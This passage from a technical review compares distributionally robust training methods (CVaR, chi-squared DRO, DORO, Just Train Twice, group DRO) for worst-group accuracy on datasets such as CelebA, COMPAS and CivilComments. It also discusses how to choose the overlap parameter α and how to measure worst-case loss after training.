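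The Yelp experiment is also unusually favourable because it has half a million minority sentences at every α*. In most datasets, a group with a small share also has few examples, as in the typed-digit experiment. Both experiments paired sources that are easy to tell apart, which makes it more likely that the examples with high losses belong to the hidden minority. Groups defined by age, region or occupation can be much harder to tell apart, and the highest losses may be spread across all of them.

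*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* reports a very different result on real tabular data. One experiment adapted a pretrained model using a chi-squared ball over individual examples, without group labels. Averaged over five datasets, worst-group accuracy was 47.3% at α = 1, 47.2% at α = 0.6 and 37.1% at α = 0.1. Average accuracy over groups also fell, from 73.3% to 69.4%. In a second set of six tasks, α = 1 again had the best worst-group accuracy of the values tested.

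## What happens on real data with natural subgroups?

On real data, lowering α has helped the worst group in some experiments and harmed it in others, and the value that theory recommends has often not been the best. In most of the experiments with a known overlap, researchers chose two sources and mixed them. Real datasets contain groups that nobody designed, such as men with blond hair or comments that mention a religion, as well as wrong labels and people whose outcomes no model could predict.

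### Three datasets without group labels in training

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues trained models with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments without group labels, then measured accuracy on overlapping groups. COMPAS had four groups (white people, people of other races, men and women). The other two datasets had 16 each, one for each pairing of one of eight attributes with one of two labels. The models were a small two-layer network for COMPAS, the image network ResNet-18 for CelebA and the pretrained language model BERT for CivilComments.

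They also tested DORO, their own modification, which discards the highest-loss examples before applying α. For every method, they chose the settings and training epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so group labels did affect the results. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3%, 68.8% | 95.0%, 53.9% | 92.0%, 64.6% |
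| CVaR | 68.5%, 68.2% | 82.8%, 66.4% | 89.1%, 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4%, 69.1% | 92.9%, 72.2% | 90.5%, 68.0% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.9%, 67.3% | 83.9%, 67.8% | 90.1%, 65.6% |
| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 69.6%, 69.2% | 82.2%, 68.3% | 90.1%, 67.2% |

On CelebA, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 12.2. That drop is large enough that a model that always predicted "not blond" would have a higher average accuracy than CVaR, since about 85% of the people in the training images are not blond. On COMPAS, both DRO methods lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments, CVaR lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points and did not improve worst-group accuracy.

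DORO improved CVaR on all three datasets, but it lowered the average accuracy of chi-squared DRO on CelebA. On CelebA, DORO raised worst-group accuracy by 18.2 points over ERM, while average accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The gains on COMPAS were at most 0.4 points, and the margins of error on CivilComments were 2 to 3 points.

Training with DRO was also unstable. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 8.6 points for ERM, 21.5 for CVaR and 16.8 for CVaR with DORO. The scores in the table come from the best epoch of each run, and a model from the last epoch could be much worse.

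### What outliers do to the worst case

Zhai and colleagues blame outliers for much of this, since mislabelled or unusual examples tend to have high losses.

They tested the idea on COMPAS, which had 5,049 training examples. On the original data, DRO's training and test losses fell steadily while its accuracy jumped up and down, so the optimiser seemed to be working. They then trained a model with ERM and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, doing this five times in total, which left 4,049 examples. DRO became stable and accurate on this reduced set. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM became only slightly worse, but DRO's accuracy dropped sharply and became unstable again.

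The critical share offers another explanation, which doesn't require errors in the data. ERM misclassified about 31% of people here. If no classifier can do much better, the critical share is about 0.6, and Zhai and colleagues used a lower value, α = 0.5, for their main COMPAS results. The critical share may also explain joint DRO's poor results on COMPAS in the earlier experiment.

If the 1,000 people removed were all misclassified, the error rate among the rest would be about 14%, which gives a critical share of 0.28. Flipping 20% of the labels would bring the critical share back up to about 0.57. DRO would then have failed in the two cases where α was below the critical share and worked in the one where α was above it. Below the critical share, DRO pushes predictions towards one half, where a small change in the parameters can reverse many predicted labels. This would explain why accuracy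 jumped while the loss fell.

Removing these examples does no harm if they were recording errors. But if they were people whose behaviour is hard to predict from the recorded features, they belong to the population, and the test data will contain more people like them.

### Discarding the highest losses first

DORO assumes that the training data consist of a clean distribution and a share ε of outliers, which can follow any distribution. It looks for the share ε whose removal leaves the lowest worst-case loss:

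$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon} = \inf_{P'}\left\{\text{CVaR}_\alpha(P') : P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon\tilde P'\right\}.$$

Here $P'$ is the distribution that remains and $\tilde P'$ is the part removed. For a fixed model, the solution is to remove the examples with the highest losses. With 1,000 examples, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, DORO drops the 50 highest losses, averages the next 95 (a tenth of the remaining 950) and ignores the other 855.

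DORO repeats this on every batch with the current losses, so an example dropped at one step can return at another. The best CelebA result used batches of 400, ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, so at each step the algorithm dropped two images and learned from the 80 or so with the next-highest losses. On COMPAS, the best ε was 0.2, about the same share of the data as the 1,000 examples removed by hand.

Zhai and colleagues prove a version of the CVaR guarantee for data with outliers. Let α be the smallest group's share of the clean data, and suppose that the average squared loss on the clean data is at most $\sigma^2$ for every model. If ε is at least the true share of outliers, then

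$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell] \;\le\; 3\,\max\left\{\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\ \frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}.$$

The second term does not shrink with more data, and it grows as α falls. For CelebA, where the smallest group (blond men) makes up 0.85% of the training images, ε = 0.005 makes the bound at least 25σ, which is too high to be useful.

Some harm of this kind is unavoidable. If the $2k$-th moment of the loss is bounded, outliers raise the CVaR of DORO's solution by at most order $\varepsilon^{1-1/(2k)}/\alpha$, and Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order. For the chi-squared ball, the exponent of $\varepsilon$ is only $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2k}$. With $k = 2$ and 1% outliers, the power of $\varepsilon$ is about 0.03 for CVaR and 0.3 for chi-squared, so chi-squared DRO is much more exposed to outliers, ignoring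 constants.

Their proof compares model A, which has no loss on 99% of the training data and a loss of 10 on the remaining 1%, with model B, which has a loss of 0.5 on everything. At α = 0.1, if the 1% are a real subpopulation, A has a CVaR of 1 and B is better, with a CVaR of 0.5. If the 1% are outliers, A has a CVaR of 0 on the clean data and is better. The training data are identical in both cases, so the better model cannot be identified from them. DORO with ε = 0.01 would choose A even if the 1% were a real subpopulation, which would then have a loss of 10.

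CelebA's training set has only 1,387 images of blond men, so discarding 1% of the set, or 1,628 images, could remove all of them. With α fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.005 and fell when ε was larger. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the images are outliers. But the same pattern would appear if larger values of ε removed too many blond men, and we can't tell the two causes apart from accuracy alone.

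### The same method for survival data

The survival models of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, also combine α and ε. For ordinary losses, which are averages over examples, their method reduces to CVaR with DORO. Survival losses compare people with one another, so removing one person changes the losses of others, and sorting the losses is not enough. Their algorithm therefore alternately updates two sets of weights, one to reduce the influence of possible outliers and one to find the worst subpopulation of what remains.

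They tested it on METABRIC, a dataset of 1,793 breast cancer patients, and FLC, which comes from a study of blood proteins and survival in the general population. They used clinical variables to define four groups in each dataset, but did not use the groups to train or select models. They added outliers by giving the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk (5% for the neural networks) new survival times that reversed the relation between risk and survival. The table gives the C-index, first overall and then for the worst group.

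| Dataset and model | Standard Cox model | Chi-squared DRO | Method with α and ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC, linear | 0.618, 0.501 | 0.667, 0.574 | 0.684, 0.613 |
| METABRIC, neural | 0.601, 0.508 | 0.644, 0.533 | 0.661, 0.585 |
| FLC, linear | 0.793, 0.618 | 0.797, 0.626 | 0.798, 0.631 |
| FLC, neural | 0.782, 0.623 | 0.785, 0.624 | 0.777, 0.630 |

On METABRIC, the standard linear model ranked patients in its worst group no better than chance, and the new method improved both scores. On FLC, the differences in the worst group's C-index, which measures only ranking, were smaller than the variation between runs. The new method ranked people there as well as before, but it made the linear model's predicted survival probabilities less accurate. Their integrated Brier score, the squared error averaged over time, rose from 0.100 to 0.119.

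A simulation shows what happens when ε is too large. The training data had 1,000 people, 8% from a minority and 2% outliers, and α was 0.1.

| Method | Overall C-index | Worst-group C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox model | 0.782 | 0.449 |
| α = 0.1, ε = 0 | 0.592 | 0.441 |
| α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 | 0.716 | 0.522 |
| α = 0.1, ε = 0.02 | 0.746 | 0.455 |
| α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 | 0.774 | 0.460 |

At ε = 0.05, the model was almost the same as the standard model, probably because the 5% that the method could remove included much of the minority. The best value of ε is hard to determine because worst-group scores varied by 0.04 to 0.08 between runs. With 500 people instead of 1,000, ε = 0.02 gave the best worst-group score.

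### Why was the best α so high?

The CVaR guarantee covers blond men in CelebA only if α is 0.0085 or less. When Zhai and colleagues varied α, average accuracy generally rose with it, as theory predicts. But worst-group accuracy was highest at α far above 0.0085. With ε = 0.01, both versions of DORO had their highest worst-group accuracy at α = 0.25 and lower accuracy at 0.3.

Accuracy can change abruptly between two values of α. Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.1 in ordinary CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 49.9% to 66.4% but reduced average accuracy from 95.5% to 82.8%. Both scores at α = 0.2 were close to ERM's.

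Part of the apparent difference between CVaR and chi-squared DRO arises because α means different things in the two methods. In the main CelebA results from Zhai and colleagues, the best α was 0.1 for CVaR and 0.25 for chi-squared DRO. They used the squared formula for the radius, so their chi-squared ball at α = 0.25 has a radius of 4.5 and contains every subpopulation with at least 10% of the data. Both methods therefore worked best with the same minimum protected share, 10%, which is about 12 times the share of blond men.

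Outliers are one possible reason. If 0.5% of the images are outliers, they could fill more than half of the worst-case distribution at α = 0.0085, but only 2% of it at α = 0.25. This cannot be the whole explanation, because discarding outliers should then have made a smaller α work. The best α for CVaR instead rose from 0.1 to 0.2 when DORO was added. (The comparison is imperfect, since DORO may also have discarded some of the blond men.)

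A small α also leaves few examples to learn from. At α = 0.0085, only three or four images in a batch of 400 contribute to the gradient. Changing the batch size while keeping α fixed would test this explanation, but the experiment used a single batch size for CelebA.

It is also possible that most of the hardest 0.85% of images do not show blond men. A larger α would then help by including more images of blond men, along with many others. Overfitting could also contribute, because α has little effect once a network fits all its training examples.

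One of Kim and colleagues' simulations avoided several of these difficulties. The data had no outliers, and the minority made up 5% of the training set. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05, the minority's true share, improved the worst-group C-index, though the overall C-index dropped slightly at 0.05. The α that theory recommends can therefore work well when the data are clean and the minority differs clearly from the majority.

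The best α can also differ between training setups on the same dataset. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) also tuned CVaR on CelebA in *Just Train Twice*, using a larger, pretrained network and a much stronger penalty on the parameters than Zhai and colleagues did. They tried α = 0.0085, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the smallest value did best. It gave an average accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.4%, almost the same as the 82.8% and 66.4% that Zhai and colleagues got with an α about 12 times as high. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues used batches of 128 images, so at α = 0.0085 each update depended almost entirely on the one image with the highest loss.

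### Reweighting a fixed set of examples

*Just Train Twice* proposes a simpler way to find a small group without group labels in training. The method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs and record the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model with ERM on the same data, but repeat each recorded example a fixed number of times.

The first stage must stop early, because a network that fits every training example makes no mistakes to record. CVaR, by contrast, reselects its high-loss examples at every step.

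Liu and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, tuning every method for worst-group accuracy on validation data. Each cell shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO, with group labels | Best α for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3%, 72.6% | 96.0%, 75.9% | 93.3%, 86.7% | 93.5%, 91.4% | 0.2 |
| CelebA | 95.6%, 47.2% | 82.5%, 64.4% | 88.0%, 81.1% | 92.9%, 88.9% | 0.0085 |
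| MultiNLI | 82.4%, 67.9% | 82.0%, 68.0% | 78.6%, 72.6% | 81.4%, 77.7% | 0.5 |
| CivilComments | 92.6%, 57.4% | 92.5%, 60.5% | 91.1%, 69.3% | 88.9%, 69.9% | 0.5 |

Averaged over the datasets, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 3.7. The corresponding changes were 16.2 and 4.2 points for JTT, and 20.7 and 2.8 for group DRO. The size of the trade-off thus depends heavily on how well a method finds the right examples. In three of the four datasets, the best α for CVaR was far above the smallest group's share, although the search covered only three or four values.

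JTT has no α, but its weights imply one. If the recorded examples make up a share $s$ of the data and the second stage uses each of them λ times, the largest density ratio is $\lambda/(\lambda s + 1 - s)$. The weighted data therefore have a true overlap of

$$\alpha^* = s + \frac{1-s}{\lambda}.$$

On CelebA, λ was 50, and Liu and colleagues' figures imply that the first model misclassified about 8.6% of the training images. Together these values give a true overlap of about 0.1. The same calculation gives about 0.06 for Waterbirds, 0.3 for CivilComments and 0.4 for MultiNLI. JTT therefore helped small groups with much milder reweighting than the CVaR guarantee requires.

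The CelebA images that JTT recorded included 95% of the blond men in the training set, and 9.4% of the recorded images showed blond men. CVaR's worst 0.85% of images had a slightly higher proportion of blond men, but included only 13% of those in the training set. Blond men received about 13% of the total weight under CVaR and about 8% under JTT. CVaR still did worse on them, so total weight cannot explain the difference. A more likely cause is that CVaR used only about 180 images of blond men at any one time, compared with about 1,300 for JTT, and ignored nearly all the other training images.

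On Waterbirds, water birds on land made up 19% of JTT's recorded examples. They made up between 1% and 10% of CVaR's worst-case set during training, and at times that set included as few as 20% of all the water birds on land.

Liu and colleagues then made JTT more like CVaR by updating its list of mistakes during the second stage. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the list every 50 epochs, 86.8% at every 30, 72.1% at every 20 and 77.1% at every 10. Frequent changes to the weighted set therefore seem harmful in themselves, at least on this dataset.

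Another test replaced each recorded Waterbirds example with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%, so the mix of groups among the recorded examples mattered far more than which examples were recorded. This is a problem for CVaR over individual examples, which selects them purely by their loss.

### Balancing classes and groups

Some of JTT's benefit comes from correcting the balance between classes. Only 23% of the training images in Waterbirds show water birds. JTT's list contained many water birds on water, even though their background matches their class. When Liu and colleagues removed these birds from the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

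On CivilComments, class balance may account for nearly all of the benefit. In every group, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the first model's list of mistakes as in the training data, while non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common. The first model had apparently classified almost every comment as non-toxic, so the list was close to a list of all the toxic comments. Using each one six times raised their share of the training weight from about 11% to 43%. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels gives a worst-group accuracy on CivilComments comparable to group DRO's. Label balancing needs neither group labels in training nor a value for α.

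With group labels, one can balance the groups by repeating examples from small ones or removing examples from large ones. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang et al., 2026) describes this as a simple and effective baseline. It corresponds to a single distribution in the α set. If the smallest of $K$ groups has share π, weighting the groups equally multiplies that share by $1/(K\pi)$, so the true overlap is $K\pi$. This is 4.7% for the four groups in Waterbirds and 3.4% for the four in CelebA. Balancing fixes the weights in advance, whereas group DRO keeps moving weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

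Pan and colleagues asked whether exact balance is necessary. In their theoretical model, each example has a useful feature and a potentially misleading one, both with normally distributed noise. A linear classifier trained on balanced data ignores the misleading feature and is right 92.1% of the time in every group. They calculated the accuracy for 117,649 training mixes of the four groups, always testing on balanced data. A tenth of these mixes gave an average accuracy of at least 91.8%, and some of that tenth were far from balanced.

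Moderate imbalance lowers this average over groups only slightly, but it lowers the worst group's accuracy more. By their formula, a classifier that gives the misleading feature a tenth of the weight of the useful one has an average accuracy of 91.8%, with 93.9% in groups where the misleading feature points to the right answer and 89.7% in groups where it points to the wrong one.

Pan and colleagues use the slope of the accuracy formula to decide which group to collect more data from. When collecting data is an option, this can be a better use of group labels than reweighting, because new examples add information.

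### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tends to build group structure into the uncertainty set instead of relying on α alone. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extends group DRO by also letting each group's distribution shift. It measures these shifts by Wasserstein distance, like the hierarchical set described earlier, but applies them to the examples themselves instead of the network's representation of them.

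They tested it on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The six groups combined three race categories with the two income labels. Education levels were equally common in the training data but had their natural frequencies in the test data. The table shows means over ten runs.

| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
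| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with shifts within groups | 71.5% | 61.3% |

DRO without groups did worse than ERM on both measures, but it used one Wasserstein ball around the whole training set, so this result doesn't test CVaR. Most of the improvement came from adding the groups. Allowing shifts within them raised worst-group accuracy by another 5 points, about as much as the scores varied between runs. When Konti and colleagues varied the mix of education levels in the test data more widely, their method's advantage over group DRO grew, with worst-group accuracy of 60% to 63% against about 40% to 45%.

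Both measures appear to improve together here, but the mean weights all groups equally, regardless of size. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have an accuracy of 76% over the population but a mean accuracy of 50% over the six groups. A method can therefore raise the mean over groups while lowering accuracy over the population, and we can't tell from Konti and colleagues' figures whether that happened.

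*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* uses the same kind of mean. It studies TabPFN, a large pretrained network that takes a table of labelled examples as input and predicts the labels of new rows. Pretraining did not remove the gap between groups. In a simulation where two majority groups made up 90% of the labelled examples, TabPFN's accuracy averaged 66% over the groups but was only 31% on the worst group.

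The paper's method estimates groups by clustering the network's internal representations within each class. It then applies group DRO to these clusters and updates only 0.016% of the network's parameters, which control how much attention each new row gives to the labelled examples. The second dataset in the table, ACS Income, contains census data from three American states.

| Test | TabPFN: mean, worst group | With group DRO on clusters: mean, worst group |
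|---|---|---|
| Five tabular datasets | 73.8%, 47.9% | 79.3%, 72.6% |
| ACS Income, same state | 79.6%, 66.8% | 79.2%, 71.1% |
| ACS Income, different state | 78.2%, 64.2% | 78.5%, 68.3% |

The gain on the five datasets came from the objective, since updating the same parameters with ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of only 47.3%. It also depended on using clusters rather than individual examples as the units. In the paper's earlier experiment, a chi-squared ball over individual examples brought no improvement at any α. Clustering within each class avoids the problem of isolated high-loss examples. It also lets group DRO correct an imbalance between classes, which may account for part of the gain.

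Group DRO on clusters does not help everywhere. In Massachusetts, where TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was already 77.0%, it lowered that accuracy to 70.9% and the mean over groups from 83.0% to 80.0%.

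## How can the overlap parameter be chosen when the test population is unknown?

The best α in these experiments varied with the dataset, the network and the outliers, and researchers usually used group labels to find it. Without labels or knowledge of the test population, the choice has to rest on an assumption. One can assume a minimum group size, or tune α on data that stand in for the unknown population. One can also train models by any method and measure their worst-case loss afterwards.

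### Starting from the smallest group to protect

The CVaR guarantee suggests setting α to the share of the smallest group that needs protection. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, do this for 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, they use the share of the smallest such group, which is 5% of the data.

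The resulting α depends on how finely the population is divided. Splitting the smallest warfarin group equally by sex would halve α to 2.5% and leave about 120 patients to learn from instead of 240.

α can be larger if the shift is limited. If a group makes up 5% of the training data and will make up at most 20% of future users, its share can grow at most fourfold, so α = 0.25 is low enough. Choosing α this way requires only a rough forecast of the test population, not its exact make-up.

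Neither calculation gives the α that produces the best model. On CelebA, the best α was sometimes about 12 times the smallest group's share, so the theoretical value works better as a starting point for tuning.

### Tuning with group labels

If the validation data have group labels, one can train at several values of α and keep the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues call this an "oracle" strategy because it uses group labels, which CVaR is meant to make unnecessary. It needs fewer labels than group DRO, but someone still has to define the groups and label examples from each.

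Small groups also make the scores noisy. If a model is right on 70% of a group with 100 validation examples, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the best score among dozens of models may be partly due to luck.

Using group labels to select a model can improve ERM too. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested DRO and several variants of ERM on patient subpopulations, including choosing the ERM model with the best worst-case performance, training separately on each group and sampling the groups equally. These variants typically did better than DRO and had no DRO settings to tune. But no method consistently improved on ERM trained on all the data, and small groups with few medical events made the comparisons imprecise. A fair test of DRO therefore has to give ERM the same group labels for validation.

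### Tuning on substitutes for the test population

Duchi and Namkoong propose two rules of thumb for choosing the radius ρ and the type of divergence, which together serve the same purpose as α. The first sorts the training data by outcome and cuts them into five equal groups. It holds back 20% of each group, trains on the rest and scores each model by its average loss on the worst of the five held-back sets. The second applies when a small sample from a worse-than-average group is available, and picks the settings with the lowest loss on that sample.

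They tested the first rule on the simulated regression described earlier, where 10% of 1,000 training examples follow a different linear relation. (The preprint lists the coefficients (1, 1) for both the majority and the minority, which must be a misprint, because identical groups could not have the different losses it reports.) The rule reduced the minority's loss and raised the average loss very little. Each of the five groups contained both majority and minority examples, so the rule worked without separating them. This is probably because extreme outcomes tend to come from extreme inputs, where wrong coefficients cause the largest errors.

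In classification, sorting by outcome amounts to scoring the worst class, which can miss a small group within a class. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set. A model that got all of them wrong and every blond woman right would still be 94% accurate on the blond class.

The second simulation had infinitely many groups, each with a value $G$ between 0 and 1 that set its coefficients between two extremes. Low values were less common, and the group of interest was $G = 0$. Duchi and Namkoong tuned the overlap parameter on 100 examples from $G = 0.5$ and got good performance at $G = 0$ with little loss in average performance. The first rule was somewhat too cautious here.

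This test was more favourable to the second rule than it looks. Under the printed formula, $G$ averages 0.6, so ERM fits roughly the coefficients of $G = 0.6$. The most robust model fits those of $G = 0.5$, midway between the extremes, and the tuning sample also came from $G = 0.5$. ERM's error from wrong coefficients is smaller there than on average, so the sample did not come from a group that ERM serves badly. A sample from $G = 0.8$ would have favoured ERM over the most robust model. The rule therefore depends on finding a sample that differs from the average in the same direction as the people who need protection.

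According to Duchi and Namkoong, how to choose these settings in general is an open question. The formal guarantee still covers only the distributions inside the chosen ball.

### Tuning without group labels

Computing the CVaR on unlabelled validation data is a circular way to choose α, because the result depends on the α used for scoring. Scoring each model at the α used to train it favours α = 1, because the lowest achievable worst-case loss never decreases as α falls. Scoring every model at a common value, such as 0.1, favours the model trained at that value, at least with unlimited data.

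Validation CVaR might still help with other settings, such as when to stop training. Zhai and colleagues tested this on CelebA. They fixed α at 0.2 for every DRO method and used four rules to choose among the models saved during training. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Training method | Group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR after discarding outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
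| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

Without group labels, ERM did at least as well as every DRO method under all three rules, so most of the measured benefit of DRO on this dataset depended on group labels in the validation set.

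The CVaR rules failed because CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst-group loss. A model can lower CVaR by doing better on hard examples from any group, while doing no better, or even worse, on blond men. For CVaR with DORO, the models chosen for lowest CVaR had an average accuracy of 95.6%, the same as those chosen for highest average accuracy. The models chosen using group labels averaged 92.9%.

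Zhai and colleagues infer from the zero-one result of Hu and colleagues that no rule without group information can be provably better than picking the highest average accuracy. Any such rule's choice is no better on some set of groups. A rule can do better only by assuming something about the groups.

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make such an assumption in their P-DRO method. A second neural network, the adversary, represents the test distribution and learns to give more weight to text the classifier handles badly. Because the adversary is a language model, similar sentences tend to get similar weights.

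Michel and colleagues' selection rule, Minmax, reuses the adversaries saved during training. It computes each classifier's validation loss under the weights of every saved adversary and picks the classifier whose highest loss is lowest. The rule discards any adversary whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the training distribution exceeds log 10. A subpopulation with share α has a divergence of log(1/α), so this limit allows every subpopulation of at least 10%. Minmax therefore still depends on a value of α, which Michel and colleagues set after preliminary experiments.

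They tested the rule on film reviews with a misleading clue. They added "so," to the start of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones, which made four groups, one for each combination of sentiment and presence or absence of "so,". The table gives worst-group validation accuracy.

| Selection rule | Choosing when to stop | Choosing the adversary's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy | 0.0% | 31.0% |
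| Minmax without the divergence limit | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| Minmax with the limit | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| Group labels | 51.0% | 38.3% |

Minmax recovered about 60% of the accuracy available from stopping with group labels. Its scores had standard deviations of 10 to 13 points, so the differences in the last column are weak evidence. Minmax fell short partly because it checks only the distributions that the adversaries found, and these may not match the worst group.

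Michel and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect offensive tweets in two datasets. They grouped the tweets by label and by variety of English, which another classifier had estimated. Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy, first without group labels in validation and then with them.

| Method | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.2%, 53.2% | 19.6%, 34.1% |
| Topic CVaR | 45.3%, 52.0% | 16.5%, 34.8% |
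| DRO with a Kullback-Leibler ball | 54.1%, 49.4% | 17.5%, 43.1% |
| P-DRO | 69.1%, 63.1% | 30.3%, 47.6% |

P-DRO did best in every column. But on the larger dataset, ERM with validation labels beat P-DRO without them, so the labels helped more than changing the training method. On the smaller dataset, two methods did worse when selected with labels, possibly because some groups had too few validation examples for reliable scores.

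### Measuring worst-case loss after training

Li and colleagues separate the α used in training from the subpopulation size used in evaluation. They take a trained model, choose the attributes that may shift, such as age and race, and plot the model's worst-case loss against the subpopulation's share of the population. This works for any model, including one trained with ERM. For models trained at different α, the curves show which has the lowest worst-case loss at the required subpopulation size, so the training α can be tuned like any other hyperparameter.

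The attributes need not be labels for known groups. As with the marginal set, the worst-case loss is the CVaR of the expected losses, here given the attributes. Li and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Set aside one part of the evaluation data and use the rest to train a second model that predicts the loss from the attributes.
2. Find the threshold above which the worst share α of the predicted losses lies.
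3. On the part set aside, average the worst share α of the predicted losses.
4. Correct this figure using the differences between actual and predicted losses above the threshold.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

If exactly a share α of the set-aside examples lies above the threshold, the predicted losses cancel, and the estimate is the average actual loss of the examples for which the second model predicted the highest losses. These examples are a subpopulation of share α, so their expected loss cannot exceed the true worst case. An inaccurate second model will therefore tend to miss the worst-off people and make the first model look safer than it is.

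On the warfarin data, Li and colleagues let all patient features shift. Linear regression did about as well as three more complex models at every subpopulation share down to 5%, which supports using the simplest model. But for all four models, the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average.

A second test used satellite images labelled with 62 types of land use. Li and colleagues drew the curves from images taken up to 2013 and checked the models on images from 2016 to 2018. CLIP WiSE-FT is based on a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, while the other models are based on networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average log losses.

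| Model | Images up to 2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | Images from Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

DenseNet with IRM, a training method meant to find features that work in every domain, had the lowest average loss on the earlier images. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as the share fell, and it also had the lowest loss on the later images. The later images are not strictly a subpopulation of the earlier ones, so no guarantee covered them. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only four models and Li and colleagues had included one of them because it was known to be robust.

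### Reading a curve

Suppose a clinic compares two models on three types of patient. The loss is the error rate.

| Type of patient | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 80% | 36% |
| Second | 15% | 40% | 36% |
| Third | 80% | 12.5% | 21% |

Filling the worst-case population with the highest-loss types first gives each model's curve:

| Subpopulation share | Model A, worst-case error | Model B, worst-case error |
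|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 27% |
| 20% | 50% | 36% |
| 10% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% | 80% | 36% |

Model A is better on average, but the curves cross at a share of about 53%, and Model B is better for subpopulations smaller than that. If the clinic will accept an error rate of at most 40%, Model A is acceptable for every subpopulation with at least 27% of the patients. Li and colleagues call this kind of threshold a certificate of robustness, and a smaller threshold is better. Model B's error rate never exceeds 40%, so it is acceptable at every share. With a limit of 30%, the thresholds would be 43% for Model A and 33% for Model B.

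These figures treat the error rates as known. With 5,000 patients in the evaluation data, the worst 5% contains 250 people, and the 95% margin of error around 36% is about 6 points, so the true rate could be above 40%. For the worst 20%, the margin is about 3 points. The data therefore support the claim for Model B at 20% but not at 5%.

### Limiting the shift in other ways

Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the same kind of curve when some variables must keep their distribution. (They write 1 − α for the share written α here.) Taking the worst share α within each type of patient requires a separate loss threshold for each type. After simplification, their estimate is the average over patients of

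$$\hat\eta_i+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu_i\ge\hat\eta_i\}\,(\ell_i-\hat\eta_i),$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the predicted loss, $\hat\eta_i$ is the threshold and $\ell_i$ is the actual loss. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind this estimator is wrong, and that errors in the predicted losses and thresholds may bias the result. The estimator may work even if the proof is wrong, because small errors of either kind nearly cancel. Raising a threshold slightly adds to the first term and subtracts the same amount from the second on average, because a share α of the patients lies above that threshold. A small error in a predicted loss matters only for patients near the threshold, whose actual losses average about $\hat\eta_i$, so it barely changes the estimate.

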